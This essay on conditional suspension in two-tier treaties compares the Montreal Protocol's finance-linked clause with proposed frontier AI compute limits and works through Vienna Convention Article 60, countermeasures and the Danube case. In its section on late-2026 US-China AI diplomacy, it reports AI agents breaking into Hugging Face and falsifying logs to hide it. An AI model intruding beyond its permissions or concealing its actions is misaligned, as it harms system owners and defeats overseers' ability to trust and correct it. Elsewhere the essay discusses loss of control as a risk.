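# Suspending treaty restraints on an activity that endangers everyone: ozone-depleting chemicals and frontier AI

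## What conditional suspension is, and when it endangers the state that uses it

Conditional suspension is a party's right to stop performing its own treaty duty while another party fails to perform the duty it promised in exchange. The right matters most in two-tier treaties, which set different duties for richer and poorer states. In such a treaty, the advantaged party, a state that already has the restricted capability, promises money, technology or access. In return, the disadvantaged party agrees to limit or give up a restrained activity, such as making a class of chemicals or, in some current proposals, training very large artificial intelligence (AI) models.

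Under the bargain, the disadvantaged party gives up factories, sales or research from a fixed date, but the money comes in instalments, each of which depends on a parliament or ministry in another country. If the instalments stop, a poor state has few ways to respond. Its sanctions would barely affect a rich economy, and no international court can collect the debt by force. But the poor state can withhold its own restraint, which the advantaged party wanted enough to pay for. So the poor state stops restraining itself, gives its reason, and resumes the duty when the payment arrives.

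Suspension frees one party from a treaty restraint for as long as the other party's default lasts. It is narrower than withdrawal, in which a state leaves the treaty. It also differs from what *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls a relaxation condition, an agreed event after which the limit rises for every member.

A treaty may expressly grant the right to suspend. If it does not, a state must rely on general international law. It may invoke a material breach, a violation serious enough that the law of treaties allows other parties to suspend or end the treaty. Or it may take a countermeasure, a temporary and otherwise unlawful act meant to induce a wrongdoing state to comply.

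### Who bears the harm

Suspension works by hurting someone, and the remedy is easiest to use when that someone is the defaulting party.

Trade treaties come closest to conditional suspension. A tariff concession is a promise to keep import duties on a product below an agreed ceiling. In 1999, after the European Community kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle despite losing a World Trade Organization case, the organization allowed the United States to suspend concessions. The United States put duties of 100% on about $117 million a year of European goods, including Roquefort cheese. European exporters took most of the loss. American shoppers paid more for cheese, which Washington could accept, and the duties endangered nobody.

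When a state suspends an arms limit, it harms the other side's security. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals, and required them to exchange data and admit inspectors. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, complaining that NATO members had not ratified an updated version. Its neighbours lost regular information about Russian forces. Russia's own tanks posed no danger to Russia, which would have been at risk only later, if other governments armed in response.

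A state that suspends its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals harms itself as well as others. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Where they are released makes almost no difference. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its 1990 amendments, richer states pay into a fund to help poorer ones give up the chemicals. A poorer state can give notice that it cannot meet its limits because the money or technology has not arrived. If it then goes on making CFCs, it adds to skin cancer and cataracts among its own people and everyone else. But ozone loss has been slight over the tropics, where many of the poorer states lie, and severe nearer the poles, so a tropical state that suspends its limits may bear less than its share of the harm.

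A suspension is self-endangering when it exposes the suspending state, as well as others, to the danger the treaty exists to prevent. The distinction from arms control is not sharp, because a state that enlarges its nuclear arsenal also raises the odds of a war that would destroy it. But the danger from an arms race depends on another government's decision, which diplomacy may still influence, while chlorine in the stratosphere harms the state that released it without any further decision.

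The remedy was also bearable because ozone loss is an incremental harm, one that grows roughly in step with the amount and duration of the activity and stops growing when the activity stops. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the harm stops growing only after a lag, but scientists can estimate the damage from an extra year of production. Other harms are irreversible, meaning that resuming compliance cannot undo them. If a treaty guards against an irreversible harm, a suspension that ends when the money arrives may still have permanent effects.

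Treaty drafters can limit this danger in several ways. Graduated suspension proceeds in fixed steps, starting with the duties that are least dangerous to suspend, and may never reach the most dangerous ones. An unconditional core is a set of duties that no party may suspend, whatever the others do. A substitute remedy, such as compensation, responds to non-performance but leaves the restraint in force. Each gives up some of the disadvantaged party's leverage in return for safety, and how much leverage that party can accept losing depends on how much harm the restrained activity would cause if it resumed.

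### What a limit on frontier AI would restrict

Developers train a modern AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a vast body of examples and tasks, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Frontier AI development is training or research that makes AI systems more capable than any that exist. It does not include running an existing model or training a small one to sort a hospital's records.

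Nobody can measure how capable a model is before it exists, which is one reason proposals tend to limit what goes into it. A compute threshold is a treaty limit on the total number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so developers had already exceeded the proposed ceiling. Limiting compute is practical because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which inspectors can look for. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Finke points out that better algorithms and data would keep improving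 models under a fixed ceiling, so a cap would slow frontier development without stopping it.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, is the danger that would make AI resemble ozone depletion. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They argue that wars, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment might be terrible but humanity could probably survive them, whereas AI capable enough to disempower people permanently would leave no second chance. On that view, it hardly matters which country develops the AI. Finke also thinks the important risks threaten all of humanity, including states that develop no AI. If so, a state that resumed frontier training because a promised payment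 had not arrived would endanger itself, and more directly than in an arms race, because the danger would not depend on a rival's reaction.

Many people in government see the matter differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was reasoning as if in an arms competition, where the harm from one side's lack of restraint falls on the other. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as a source of growth would see it as closer to the tariff case. Finke lists autonomous AI, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the reasons a government might have for signing, and observes that parties could agree on a limit without agreeing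 on why they want it. This disagreement matters for conditional suspension because whether leaders hesitate to suspend depends on whether they believe resumed training would endanger their own state, and they may be wrong. A government that regards AI as a weapon could suspend without hesitating and endanger its own people.

It is also unclear which states would belong to which tier of a two-tier AI treaty. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a small gap compared with the one between the donors and recipients of ozone money, so China would probably bargain as a near-equal. The many states with neither frontier laboratories nor the chips to build them fit the disadvantaged tier more clearly. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as inducements to join.

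### Where AI diplomacy stood in late 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. By the end of November 2026, the two leading AI powers had gone no further than an arrangement to talk and to warn each other.

That arrangement dates from September 2026, when President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected them to take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is much broader than the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

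Many details of the channel were still undecided. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. In a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

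The two presidents' next meeting, on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, largely proved him right. Bessent had said beforehand that he hoped to build the risk-notification channel with China and to exchange practice on testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). China's summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

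The most specific result came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement's standing is weak because no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and because neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored, which TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also noted. Even a firm agreement would cover only the use of AI in war, not training runs or research.

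Beijing and Washington had set 27 November for the next session of their AI dialogue, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the session took place that day. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told reporters on 20 November that the two countries could build safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

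Relations over chips, meanwhile, were worsening. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Nvidia's H200, a second-tier processor, remained the best that China could buy under licence. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warning in early December against a "technological iron curtain". This is a problem for a two-tier treaty, because the obvious offer from an advantaged party is access to chips and computing power, and Washington currently sees withholding that access as a way to stay ahead. The offer may also lose value over time. A News reported that Alibaba was training its next flagship model on its own chips, and a state that can supply itself has less reason to accept restraint in exchange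 for access.

Suspension clauses for AI therefore exist only in proposals and argument, and even there in little detail. Finke writes that the means of weakening or ending an AI agreement have received little attention because early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions themselves. The ozone treaty contains a conditional clause that governments negotiated and operated under, for an activity that harmed them all. But the harm to the ozone layer was gradual, and a late payment led to a measurable loss of ozone. Would a remedy that worked tolerably for ozone also work for AI, where the suspending state might not get the chance to resume compliance?

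## What treaty law allows when another party breaks its promise

If a treaty has no suspension clause, two bodies of general international law apply when a state stops performing its obligations because it has not received the money it was promised. The law of treaties determines whether the state's duty of restraint is still in force. If it is, the law of state responsibility determines whether the state has a lawful excuse for breaking it. A government may plead both, but each has its own conditions.

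The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the main rules on treaties. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, so in a dispute between the two the rules would apply only as custom, the unwritten law that binds states generally. That would probably make little difference, because in 1997 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, accepted that the convention's articles on ending and suspending treaties reflect custom in many respects.

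### Article 60, clause by clause

Article 60 applies only to a material breach, which means an unlawful repudiation of the whole treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The definition sets no minimum for how serious the violation must be. In a two-tier treaty, the limit on the restrained activity is obviously essential, but the promise of money may not be. A disadvantaged party could argue that it would never have signed without the money. A donor could answer that the treaty exists to protect the ozone layer, or to prevent dangerous AI, and that funding is only one means to that end. Drafters can settle the argument in advance by declaring the payment essential. They would also need to make it a firm duty, because a state that has only promised to "endeavour" to pay can often fail to pay without violating the treaty.

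The broken promise must also be in the same treaty as the obligation being suspended. In the 1997 case the Court held that only a material breach of the treaty itself entitles the other party to end it, although violations of other rules may justify countermeasures. If Washington promised chips in a trade agreement and the limit on training was in a separate treaty, a breach of the trade agreement would not give any party the right under Article 60 to suspend the limit.

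If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, or to end it. If it has more than two, the options depend on who wants to act. The other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. In a two-tier treaty, this would require the consent of the remaining donors, who have little reason to release the recipients from their restraint.

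A party specially affected by a breach may act without anyone's consent, though only by suspending the treaty in its relations with the defaulting state. This works for landing rights, because a government can close its airports to one country's airlines and leave them open to the rest, but it works badly for CFCs. Suppose one of twenty donors stops paying and a recipient suspends its duties towards that donor. The recipient still has a duty to the other nineteen to limit CFCs, and any CFCs it made would harm them too.

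The widest right is in Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Any party except the defaulter may suspend the treaty between itself and all the other parties if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" regarding further performance. The drafters had disarmament in mind. If one party to a disarmament treaty rearms, the others cannot protect themselves by rearming only towards that party.

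A missed payment fits paragraph 2(c) awkwardly. The more natural reading of the paragraph is that the breach itself must radically change every party's position, as cheating on the limit would. A missed payment changes the recipients' position, perhaps radically if the donor was large, but barely affects the other donors. A recipient could still argue from the wording that the test concerns the character of the treaty, so that once a treaty qualifies, any material breach gives the other parties grounds to suspend it.

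Under paragraph 4, these rules give way to whatever the treaty itself provides. The parties may grant a broader right than Article 60 does, as the Montreal Protocol's members did in its Article 5, or bind themselves "under any circumstances". World Trade Organization members must obtain authorisation before suspending trade concessions.

Paragraph 5 is the only absolute bar, because no breach permits a state to suspend a humanitarian treaty's protections for people, especially its bans on reprisals against the people it protects. If one army mistreats its prisoners of war, the other may not do the same. Delegates at the Vienna conference added the paragraph by 88 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, according to *Countermeasures*, a UN compilation of the official commentary on state responsibility and the decisions that cite it.

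A state that wants to suspend a treaty must also notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes and why, and must normally wait at least three months before acting. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement. If the dispute is still unsettled after twelve months, any of them can ask for a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. Under Article 72, states must refrain during a suspension from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's return to operation. When Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia in 1992, the Court called the termination premature, chiefly because Czechoslovakia had not yet committed the breach Hungary complained of.

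### Fitzmaurice's three kinds of duty

The distinctions in Article 60 owe much to Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who reported on the law of treaties in the late 1950s for the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the convention. He classified treaty duties by whether one party's duty to comply depends on the other parties' compliance.

A reciprocal duty is one side of an exchange between two states, even if a hundred states have signed the same treaty. Diplomatic privileges are a standard example. If one government denies them to another's diplomats, the second may deny them in return without any loss to the other members. It therefore makes sense to suspend duties of this kind only toward the state that broke them.

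An interdependent duty makes sense for each state only if all the others perform it too. Fitzmaurice's main example was disarmament, which is also where paragraph 2(c) comes from. If one member commits a serious breach, every other member may stop performing the duty towards all members.

An integral duty binds each state whatever the others do. Fitzmaurice's examples included the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. One state's genocide does not permit another state to commit it, and paragraph 5 applies the same principle to humanitarian treaties. Similar reasoning covers a rule that passenger ships must carry enough lifeboats, since a government that dropped the rule because its treaty partner had broken it would endanger its own passengers and gain nothing.

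The lifeboat rule resembles a limit that a state would endanger itself by suspending. But each duty in a treaty is classified separately, and a two-tier treaty contains several kinds. The exchange of money for restraint is reciprocal, since the donor pays because the recipient abstains. The restraint also protects everyone, including states that neither pay nor receive money. Conditional suspension therefore uses a duty owed to all states as leverage in a dispute with a few, and most of the legal difficulties follow from this mismatch.

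### The limits on countermeasures

If Article 60 does not release a state from its duty, the state may still defend its own breach as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions in its Articles on State Responsibility. Although the Articles are not a treaty, tribunals widely treat them as a statement of customary law.

A state may take a countermeasure only in response to an actual wrong, and if it misjudges whether the other side broke the law, its countermeasure is itself a wrong. It must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and it must stop once the other side complies. A donor that cannot pay may not have committed a wrong. The International Court of Justice recalled in 1997 that governments at the Vienna conference had recognised that serious financial difficulty might excuse a state for non-payment, though they refused to make it a ground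 for suspending or ending a treaty. If the donor has a valid excuse, a recipient that resumed the restrained activity could not call it a countermeasure.

Under Article 49, the injured state may suspend only duties that it owes to the wrongdoer. A breach that also violates a third state's rights remains unlawful towards that state, but merely causing it incidental losses is not unlawful. If a government suspends a trade agreement and foreign companies go bankrupt, the companies have no complaint in international law unless they hold rights of their own. In 2008 a tribunal applied this distinction to a tax that Mexico had defended as a response to American violations of the North American Free Trade Agreement. It held that the agreement gave American investors rights separate from their government's, so a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse the harm to them.

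The duty an injured state withholds can be different from the one the other party broke, which gives it more choice than it has under Article 60. The International Law Commission points out in *Countermeasures* that some duties, such as those protecting human rights, could not decently be withheld in return, and that the injured state may already have performed its side of the bargain. In a July 2001 draft, the commission added that limiting states to replies in kind would reward a wrongdoer for committing outrages that its victim would not imitate. It is still easier for a state to show that its response is proportionate if the two duties are closely related.

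Countermeasures must also be temporary, and under Article 49(3) a state must take them "as far as possible" in a way that lets it resume performing its obligations. The commission based this on the Vienna Convention's rule against obstructing a treaty's return to operation. It acknowledged that some effects cannot be reversed. For example, a duty to give notice of an activity is useless once the activity has taken place. But it thought that inflicting irreparable damage on the wrongdoer could amount to punishment, which the articles do not allow. If several lawful and effective countermeasures are available, the state should choose one that lets it resume its obligations.

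Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that involve force, violate fundamental human rights, amount to reprisals forbidden by humanitarian law or depart from a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which states cannot exempt themselves even by treaty. A state taking countermeasures must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and follow any dispute procedure that it shares with the wrongdoer. If it could suspend that procedure, it could avoid a ruling on its countermeasures.

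Article 51 requires proportionality, meaning that the response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. Tribunals apply the test loosely. In a 1978 case, France had stopped Pan Am from changing to another aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris, and the United States threatened to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. The American measure would have cost more, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate, because the dispute also involved a principle that mattered to American aviation policy as a whole. They admitted that their assessment was very approximate.

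### The diversion of the Danube

The Court applied these conditions most fully in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997), the closest precedent for a state that answers a broken promise with a physical act that is hard to undo. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and jointly run a system of locks and power stations on the Danube. Hungary, worried about environmental damage and under domestic pressure, suspended and then abandoned most of its share of the work. Czechoslovakia, which had nearly finished its main plant at Gabčíkovo, repeatedly asked Hungary to resume. Hungary refused but offered compensation. Czechoslovakia then turned to Variant C, a dam on its own territory at Čunovo. In October 1992 it closed the riverbed and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into a canal feeding the power station.

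Hungary had broken the treaty, and Czechoslovakia had asked it to return to compliance, so two conditions for a countermeasure were met. The Court nevertheless held the diversion unlawful because it was disproportionate. By taking sole control of a shared river, Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz wetlands. Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a project that the two countries would run together. Having decided the point on proportionality, the Court said it did not need to rule on whether a countermeasure must also be reversible, even though this was its most important case on an environmental countermeasure.

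Not all the judges agreed. In an opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1997), one judge firmly believed that Czechoslovakia was entitled to operate Variant C as a countermeasure for as long as Hungary persisted in its breach. The majority held that Czechoslovakia had acted lawfully from November 1991 until October 1992, while it was only building works on its own territory that it could still have abandoned if the two sides had reached an agreement. They held that the wrong began only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river.

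### The plea of non-performance

A third defence, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, is the closest of the three to the ordinary idea of conditional suspension. Under this plea, which lawyers trace to Roman law, a party need not perform its half of a bargain while the other party fails to perform the corresponding half. For example, a buyer who has not received the goods does not have to pay for them. In treaty law the plea covers only duties closely tied to the broken one, so it is narrower than a countermeasure, which may suspend any duty that the injured state owes to the wrongdoer.

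Greece relied on the *exceptio* in the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011). In a 1995 agreement, Greece had promised not to object to its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, joining international organisations under a provisional name. In 2008 it objected to the country's admission to NATO. Greece argued that Macedonia had first broken several linked duties, including a duty to negotiate in good faith over the name. It presented the *exceptio* as a general principle of law that had looser conditions than suspension or countermeasures and required no prior notice. Macedonia replied that Greece had not shown that such a principle exists, and that Article 60 is a complete set of rules for responding to material breaches.

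As Greece had framed its defences, each required an earlier breach by Macedonia and a connection between that breach and Greece's objection to Macedonia's NATO membership. The Court found only one breach, the use of a prohibited symbol in 2004, which had ended years before Greece objected. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the *exceptio* is part of international law. Judge Simma (2011), in *Application of Interim Accord*, agreed with rejecting all three defences, partly because the breach was so isolated. The Court found by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken the agreement, according to the International Law Observer, a legal blog.

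The Court's treatment of the duty to negotiate matters for two-tier treaties, in which advantaged parties often prefer to promise talks on technology or access because such promises commit them to little. The Court noted that sixteen years without agreement did not prove bad faith, and it drew on an older arbitration that had required clear and convincing evidence. A disadvantaged party that agreed to firm restraint in return for a promise of talks would therefore have great difficulty proving a breach, and without a breach it could not use any of the three defences.

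### Why these rules suit environmental treaties badly

*Environmental non-compliance procedures and international law* (2009, first printed in 2000) argues more broadly that the traditional rules on material breach and state responsibility are "inappropriate – and, indeed, unable –" to deal fully with failures to comply with environmental treaties. One reason is that the duties are not reciprocal. A state that emits too much of a chemical does not withhold a benefit from a particular partner, and a partner that emitted more in reply would only add to the damage. The rules also work poorly for harm to the global commons, such as the high seas and the atmosphere, where it is hard to say whom a breach has injured.

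James Crawford, who guided the Articles on State Responsibility to completion, illustrated this second difficulty with the duty not to emit excess CFCs. He observed that some duties, like this one, may not be owed chiefly to any particular state. The final articles let states that have suffered no special injury demand that a wrongdoer stop. Whether those states may also take countermeasures is disputed, and the commission left the question open because practice was still sparse.

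Governments responded to this difficulty with non-compliance procedures, in which a committee of treaty members examines why a state is falling short and tries to help it comply. The Montreal Protocol's procedure was an early example, and its committee's first president described the committee as a body more for assisting states than for settling disputes. Other environmental treaties followed, and traditional dispute settlement remained available alongside the new procedures. The British treaty lawyer Patrick Széll pointed out that stricter procedures may make states willing to accept only weaker commitments.

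The criticism applies most strongly to a duty such as the limit on CFCs, considered alone. It is weaker for the funding promise, because a donor that does not pay withholds a benefit from identifiable states, which then have an ordinary grievance. The classical rules work reasonably well for this part of the bargain. Problems arise when a recipient responds by abandoning the limit on the chemicals.

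### How the rules would apply to a limit on AI

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models above a compute threshold, advantaged parties promise money and access to computing in return, and the treaty has no suspension clause. A party could break the ban by training a model above the threshold, or an advantaged party could keep to the ban but fail to deliver what it promised. The rules lead to different results in the two cases.

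If a party breaks the ban, Article 60(2)(c) favours treating the treaty like an arms-control treaty. The breach would radically change the position of any government that fears a rival's AI, and that government could claim the right to train large models itself. Doing so would make sense if the danger is the rival's advantage, as Bessent assumed in his remarks. It would make much less sense if the danger is loss of control, because a second unrestrained developer would not protect anyone from the first and would add another source of the same danger. But paragraph 2(c) requires only that the breach has radically changed every party's position. A state need not show that suspension would make it safer, so the text would probably permit suspension on either view of the danger.

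If the breach is a missed payment, Article 60 gives the disadvantaged party much less. It is doubtful that paragraph 2(c) applies, because the default leaves most members' positions as they were. As a specially affected party, the recipient could suspend the treaty towards the defaulter, but it could not confine the danger to that party. A training run that risks loss of control endangers every member, just as CFCs do. The *exceptio* would fit the bargain best if the drafters had tied the payment and the restraint closely together, but it is uncertain whether the plea exists in international law.

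Anyone who sees the limit as a protection that each state owes to all would look to Article 60(5), which forbids suspending provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. A treaty against human extinction or permanent disempowerment fits the purpose of that rule, but it fits the wording less well. Governments wrote the paragraph for treaties that protect people such as prisoners and civilians from mistreatment. If saving lives were enough, most arms treaties would qualify too, and paragraph 2(c) would no longer apply to the treaties it was written for. Article 50 raises a similar difficulty. A state could argue that reckless training violates the right to life, which countermeasures may not affect, but it would have to show more than a disputed risk. No peremptory norm against dangerous AI exists, and the commission's 2022 list of accepted peremptory norms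 does not include even protection of the environment.

The other conditions on countermeasures favour the protective reading more strongly. Every member of the treaty, not only the defaulter, has a right to the recipient's restraint, so resuming a training run would wrong the members that had paid in full. Countermeasures must also be proportionate. Money can make good a delayed payment, and if the risk is real, a serious chance of losing control of AI would be clearly out of proportion to that loss. A government that thought the risk negligible would weigh the two differently, however, and it would be judging its own case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so no judge would automatically hear the dispute.

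Irreversible development causes the most trouble under Article 49(3). Read literally, the condition is easy to meet. It concerns the resumption of performance, and a state that has trained one model above the threshold can resume performance the next day by not training another. The same reading is possible for CFCs, but it does limited damage there because the harm is incremental. With frontier AI, the run may end in a loss of control that a later return to compliance would not undo. The ban would then, like the duty to give notice in the commission's commentary, have no value after the event. The commentary also describes the aim of countermeasures as restoring legality, not creating situations that cannot be rectified, which favours reading the condition more strictly than its words require.

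A state determined to resume training could still rely on the phrase "as far as possible" and claim that it had no other effective way to make a rich country pay. That would often be untrue, because the state may suspend any duty it owes to the defaulter, including trade concessions or patent royalties. But the poorest states have the fewest valuable duties to suspend, so the claim would be most plausible for the states that depend most on the bargain. The parallel rule in Article 72 of the Vienna Convention has no such qualification. A state that lawfully suspends a treaty must not obstruct its return to operation, and a training run that ended in loss of control would plainly do so. But that rule does not prevent a government from taking the risk in the belief that nothing will go wrong.

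Under the Danube judgment, the injured state's one lawful course is to prepare for a training run that the treaty forbids. It could collect chips, build a data centre and announce the date of the run, so long as it could still abandon the plan and the treaty did not also restrict the chips. These preparations would put some pressure on the defaulting state without yet exposing anyone to a new model, but they would also shorten the time between a dispute and a breach. The point at which preparation becomes a breach would be much harder to see than it was in 1992, when Czechoslovakia closed a riverbed with boulders in full view of Hungary, because only the developer can observe when a training run passes a compute threshold.

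## The ozone treaty: how its conditional clause worked and what delay cost

In 1990 governments wrote a link between payment and restraint into the Montreal Protocol. They have worked under it ever since, while scientists have measured the restricted chemicals in the air. The treaty therefore provides the best available evidence on suspending restraints when doing so also endangers the country that suspends them, although much of that evidence is indirect.

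The conditional clause exists because rich countries could not protect the ozone layer alone. In 1987 they used most of the world's CFCs, and most developing countries made none. But CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and useful for refrigeration, so industrialising countries would want more of them. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate from the period that India and China alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008.

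### Ten years' grace

The negotiators first offered developing countries more time. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of CFCs and halons (bromine gases for fighting fires) could put off its cuts for ten years and increase its use in the meantime, as long as it stayed under that limit. The parties weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a kilogram of a gas twice as destructive as CFC-11 counts as two. The current wording is in *Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat.

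The cap was tight by American standards, since Americans were using more than a kilogram each in the mid-1980s, but it allowed very populous countries a large total. India and China together had about two billion people in 1990, so the cap alone would have let them use some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

When the grace period ended, a country's ceiling became its own average use in 1995–97, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Using more in those three years therefore raised a country's later ceiling, up to the per-person limit. DeSombre reports that some developing countries, particularly the larger producers, raised their use until the freeze took effect in July 1999.

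For CFCs, the gap between the two tiers grew from ten years to fourteen. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000. Developing countries had ten more years under that schedule, so they had until 2010. In 1992 the richer parties moved their own end date forward to 1 January 1996, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records, but the developing countries kept theirs. Most of the delay in the ozone treaty was like this, agreed in advance and available to a country whether or not any other country had defaulted.

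### The Multilateral Fund

Extra time to comply was not enough to bring in large developing countries such as China and India. By the time of the London negotiations, according to DeSombre, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined. India's environment minister demanded compensation, and Malaysia called the treaty inequitable. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with non-members. This gave countries that imported CFCs a strong reason to join, but it was a weak incentive for China and India, which could make their own.

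The parties responded in London by setting up a financial mechanism that includes a Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), which contains the London Amendment, says the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. These are the extra costs of giving up the chemicals. If a company makes refrigerators with CFC-12, the Fund may pay for new equipment and for retraining the workers, but not for the factory that the company would have needed anyway. Contributions had to be additional to existing aid.

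Richer parties pay into the Fund on the same scale that sets their United Nations dues. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. China joined the treaty soon after the London meeting, and India joined in 1992. DeSombre reports that by early 1999 richer countries had contributed more than $847 million. The committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects, which it expected to end the use of 119,000 tonnes of chemicals a year, and about a third of that reduction had already taken place.

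### Paragraphs 5 to 7

The conditional clause is in paragraph 5 of the same article as the grace period. Under this clause, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations, and their implementation of them, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology that the richer parties promised. This principle would help, for example, a country that had to halve its CFC use from January 2005 when the Fund had not paid to convert its foam factories.

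Under paragraph 6, the country must first take "all practicable steps" to comply. If it still cannot because of inadequate money or technology, it may notify the Secretariat in writing at any time. The Secretariat immediately sends the letter to the other parties, who consider it at their next meeting. They must give "due recognition" to paragraph 5 and decide on "appropriate action", which the treaty does not define. They might find more money, extend the country's timetable or do very little.

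Under paragraph 7, no one may invoke the treaty's non-compliance procedures against the country until that meeting, which may extend the protection. Under those procedures, a committee examines shortfalls and reports to all the parties, who can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

A country that has given notice must still cut CFCs. The notice only protects it from the non-compliance procedure for a time. If the parties meet and cannot agree, that protection lapses while the limit on CFCs remains. Extending the protection, or deciding how to respond to the notice, takes the same double majority as a decision about the Fund, so donors voting together could block an extension and developing countries could block a harsh response.

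The notice also covers only the schedules for cutting production and consumption. The cap of 0.3 kilograms per person and the duties to report data and refuse trade with non-members are in other paragraphs, so on a plain reading, a country that had given notice would still have to respect them. This would have made the cap unconditional, whether or not the drafters intended it.

A month before the London meeting, UNEP's executive director had proposed something much stronger. In a paper dated 24 May 1990, which appears with UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), he suggested that developing countries' obligation to comply with the schedule "will be subject to" the financial assistance and the transfer of technology. A country that received no money could then have argued that it had no obligation. The parties instead adopted a sentence about capacity and implementation.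 A lawyer for a developing country could still argue that "will depend upon" states a legal condition rather than a prediction, but the drafting history counts against that reading.

Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, a survey of ways developing countries might force richer ones to pay, reads the clause more broadly. She thinks a country could use it to escape the penalties for non-compliance if it had no affordable substitute for methyl bromide, a fumigant used against soil pests, or if giving up the fumigant would threaten its food supply. The text only partly supports this, because the protection is temporary and the cause must be a failure of finance or technology transfer. A country would have trouble blaming the donors if no substitute had been invented yet.

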